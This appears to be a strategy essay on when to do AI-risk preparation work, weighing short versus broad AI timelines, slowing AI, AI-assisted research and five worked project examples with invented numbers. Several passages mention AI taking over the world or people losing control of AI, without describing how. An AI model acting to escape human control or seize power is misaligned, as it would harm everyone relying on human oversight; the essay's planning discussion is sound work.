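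He also tried a second model, in which work attracts more workers, so that a 1 percent increase today is still a 1 percent increase decades later. In that model, work on the later case was about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models and tentatively concluded that people were neglecting the early case. One reason might be that anyone who prepares for an early date will probably look foolish when it passes.

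Cheap AI labor could strengthen his argument. If AI raised the total work done before 2034 from 1,000 person-years to 10,000, work for 2028 would be 25 times as valuable rather than 2.5 times. This assumes that AI's work simply adds to what people have done.

### When a date is too close to prepare for

When the date is very near, the model wrongly treats neglected work as valuable even if nobody could finish it in time. If only 40 percent of the work for 2028 would be ready, that work loses its advantage in the example. The model also assumes that the first hours of work achieve the most. In the S-shaped curve that Cook and Corlouer used, extra work achieves little when preparation is very poor, so preparing for a neglected early date might be a bad use of money.

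Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If it happens by 2027, funders probably couldn't spend most of their money usefully, because they would have no time to start organizations or train researchers. If it happens in 2035, the field will have had eight more years to grow. The note gives a growth rate of 10 to 25 percent a year for one community of donors and researchers, which would make that community's resources two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

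The note's two researchers also estimated that, if people kept control of AI, the future would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a small group to seize power. They admit they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so the estimate deserves little weight.

Forethought's practical advice is more convincing. For preventing an AI takeover, it suggests that experienced people who can start immediately should give more weight to early dates, and that funders should give more weight to 2035. A programmer who already knows a software library can fix its flaws this month, but a foundation with a billion dollars may need years to find enough good projects.

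### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single year. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. His median date for it is 2038, and he gives an 80 percent chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

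Even people known for predicting early dates are very uncertain. By Ord's reading, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a 28 percent chance that AI will match top experts at nearly all mental work during the current US presidential term. He gives 35 percent for the next term, 13 percent for the one after, and 24 percent for later. On those estimates, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 percent chance of being wrong.

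Ord warns officials against picking whichever plausible date suits them, and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up. He expects it to last until shortly before the events, when only crude responses will be possible. He thinks that governments should do more to prepare for early dates, but that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more.

Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. Writing it is still the better choice if, before that discount, it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

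He wrote this in March, before AI proved several famous conjectures. Someone who now puts the five-year chance at 50 percent should choose the slow project only if it would do at least twice as much good. Defenders also have to plan around the date of the specific threat their project addresses, which may arrive long before transformative AI, since criminals can attack a hospital without it.

A distant date also makes detailed plans less useful. Ord notes that different companies, governments and technologies may matter by 2035, so he is less enthusiastic about work tailored to the current ones. An agreement with one AI company could be very valuable in 2028 but worthless by 2035 if the company has failed.

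### Leave AI the work it will do best

Ajeya Cotra's rule is to do now what later AI will be comparatively worst at. She told 80,000 Hours that AI in crunch time will think faster than people and understand the situation better, so people should concentrate on things that take a long time to set up, such as building physical infrastructure and getting society used to an idea.

The word "comparatively" matters because later AI may be better at everything. Suppose a small team has two jobs, auditing some code and arranging a supply of protective masks, and each would take 12 months today. A year from now, AI will cut the audit to one week and the supply job to ten months. The team will finish both jobs in a year and a week if it arranges the masks first, but will need 22 months if it starts with the audit.

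Cotra's example of an idea that needs time is a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI and use much of its labor for defense. AI could help work out the terms, but she thinks officials would consider such a treaty only if the idea had been familiar for years. People from both countries would still have to meet and agree.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* suggested that about 30 percent of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up useful AI applications, such as tools for forecasting, negotiation and detecting new pathogens. By the time these applications are important, it might make sense for more than half to work on them. The paper argued that each person could direct a great deal of AI labor, that few people were doing this work, and that many could do it in parallel, whereas political campaigners often compete for the same few opportunities.

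The 30 percent is a judgment rather than the result of a model, and it dates from March 2025. Progress since then is a reason to move toward the higher figure, but also to choose the work more carefully, because general models now do much of what a specialized tool would have done in 2025. Cotra's rule favors the parts of Forethought's program that AI won't do by itself, such as recording how experts work and preparing institutions to adopt the tools.

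### Does human work add to AI's work or multiply it?

Some researchers think most of the AI safety work people do now will hardly matter, because AI will do nearly all the important work during crunch time. The forum essay *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* calls this the additive model, in which progress is the sum of human and AI work, so the human share is negligible when AI's share is enormous.

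The essay contrasts this with a multiplicative model, in which people become managers of AI researchers. How much they get from the AI depends on how well they direct it and judge its results, so what they learn today makes later AI labor more productive.

The value of extra human effort depends on which model is right. If people contribute 10 units and AI adds 1,000, one more human unit raises the total by about 0.1 percent. If human understanding instead multiplies AI's contribution, raising that understanding from 10 to 11 increases the result by 10 percent.

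One respondent to the essay doubts that a shortage of expert managers will hold back research for long. The respondent expects a shortage of ways to supervise powerful AI safely, and would work on developing these first because they would help with every problem. The essay's defender objects that nobody can measure whether a method makes a catastrophe less likely. The respondent answers that a safety team could at least judge which of two plans worried it more.

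The same writer suggested three kinds of work to do before crunch time:

- problems that people must solve before they can safely use AI to speed up research
- problems that AI will do little to speed up, such as policy and very conceptual questions
- problems that a few years of effort could turn into ones that AI can speed up

Recent projects give some support to both models. The agents that proved xv6 correct sometimes got stuck without human direction, which suggests that human understanding multiplies AI's work. Lean Squad needed almost no direction, which suggests a more additive relationship. Human understanding probably multiplies AI's work only while people still choose the goals or judge the results, and people will keep doing so longer for hospital procedures than for bug reports. By the test for what ages fast, knowing what the library's users need should also stay useful longer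 than knowing how to get good code from a 2026 model.

### Should slowing AI come first?

Others would put their effort into slowing AI development. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says the core of the plan is a verified deal between the United States and China, with a ban on rapid cycles of AI improving AI. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the current race continues.

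In Rodriguez and Cox's account of the interview, he wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress. Semafor describes the aim as a temporary pause that gives the industry time to make development safe.

A slowdown can be compatible with AI-built defenses, since Cotra's plan would use the extra time to build them. She would rather move forward slowly than stop for ten years and then restart, because a restart could bring a sudden jump. She might accept somewhat more capable AI if developers steered it toward skills such as biodefense.

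In Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause in which all chips serve customers produces no new safety knowledge while existing models remain dangerous, so it matters how the time is used. Gan also asks whether a regulator could keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1 percent without delaying AI by more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

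At full speed, development would take 18 months, so the regulator has 30 months. To stay under the danger limit, safety research must halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 months even if every chip were used for it. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the deadline and the limit. His numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

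Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, the best plan was to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. The pause would let people study the actual system, but this plan would leave much less time for defenses that take years to install. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

A slowdown would help most with projects with a long fixed time. If it moved a threat date from 12 months away to 24, a 15-month project would be ready in time. A slowdown would not stop attacks that open-weight models can already carry out, so the library team would still have to fix the flaws those models can find. Cotra's own rule implies that people who want a treaty have to start early, because a treaty takes years to prepare.

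### Five projects

The table sorts five projects using invented numbers. Each verdict depends mainly on one assumption.

| Project | Verdict | Deciding assumption | When the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a critical library | Start now | 20% chance a year of a damaging attack | Below about 2% |
| Writing a protocol's specification | Prepare now, build later | Agreement takes 12 months, even with better AI | AI cuts it to 5 months or less |
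| Stockpiling masks | Start now | The masks would prevent $20 billion of harm in a pandemic | Below $1.8 billion |
| Training a specialized security model | Wait | 15% chance a month that a general model catches up | Below about 12% |
| Reserving a budget for AI labor | Prepare now, build later | 40% chance that the money comes too late | Above 90% |

Repairing the library costs $1 million, including $400,000 of AI labor whose price falls 13-fold a year. Waiting a month would save about $77,000, but if a successful attack would cost $50 million, it would also add about $830,000 in expected losses, so the team should start now. To check the assumed risk of attack, the team could give the best open-weight model a generous budget to attack the library. If the model fails, the risk may be low enough to wait for a better one. The team should also stop searching for new flaws if it already has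 more confirmed ones than its reviewers can handle.

The protocol is a set of rules that hospital devices use to exchange data, and five companies need 12 months to agree on what it should do. Writing the code and proving it correct would take ten months with today's AI but at most one month a year from now. If the companies start talking now and write the code after they agree, they finish within 13 months, well before a threat expected in 18. If they wait a year to start talking, they finish about six months too late. They could test the 12-month estimate by having a current model draft the rules for one type of message. If they settle that part in less than half the time they expected, they may be able to postpone the rest.

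**The masks** cost $100 million and last ten years in storage. Buying them a year later saves about $10 million of storage life and perhaps $8 million in interest and lower prices, but with a 1 percent yearly chance of a severe pandemic, the delay adds $200 million of expected loss. Better AI would hardly change this comparison, but poor distribution could. If a drill showed that fewer than one mask in eleven would reach the people who need it in time, the planners should fix distribution before buying more.

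**The specialized model** costs $4 million, takes six months to train and saves $1 million a month for as long as it beats general models. With a 15 percent chance each month that a general model catches up, the specialized model has only a 38 percent chance of still being ahead when it is ready. Its expected saving is $2.5 million, so the team should wait and collect test cases that any model can use. At 10 percent a month, the expected saving would be $5.3 million and the team should build it. Training the model is worth the cost if similar models have usually kept their lead for more than about eight and a half months, which the team can check.

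A foundation with $100 million expects a dollar to buy ten times as much AI labor in two years. There is a 40 percent chance that any money it reserves will be useless, because the danger arrives first or developers stop selling their best models. If returns diminish as Cotton-Barratt describes and there are no other funders, the best plan is to spend $44 million now and reserve $56 million. The size of the expected price drop makes little difference, and the foundation should still spend $40 million now if a dollar would buy a hundred times as much. But if the chance of being too late rose to 70 percent, it should spend $78 million now.

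The foundation could learn more about that chance by placing a large trial order for AI labor. If the foundation takes a year to approve the order, or the developer refuses to sell its best model, the foundation should spend more now. It doesn't need to get the split exactly right, because in most of the cases Cook and Corlouer modeled, the best spending schedule did only 5 to 15 percent better than spending just the interest.
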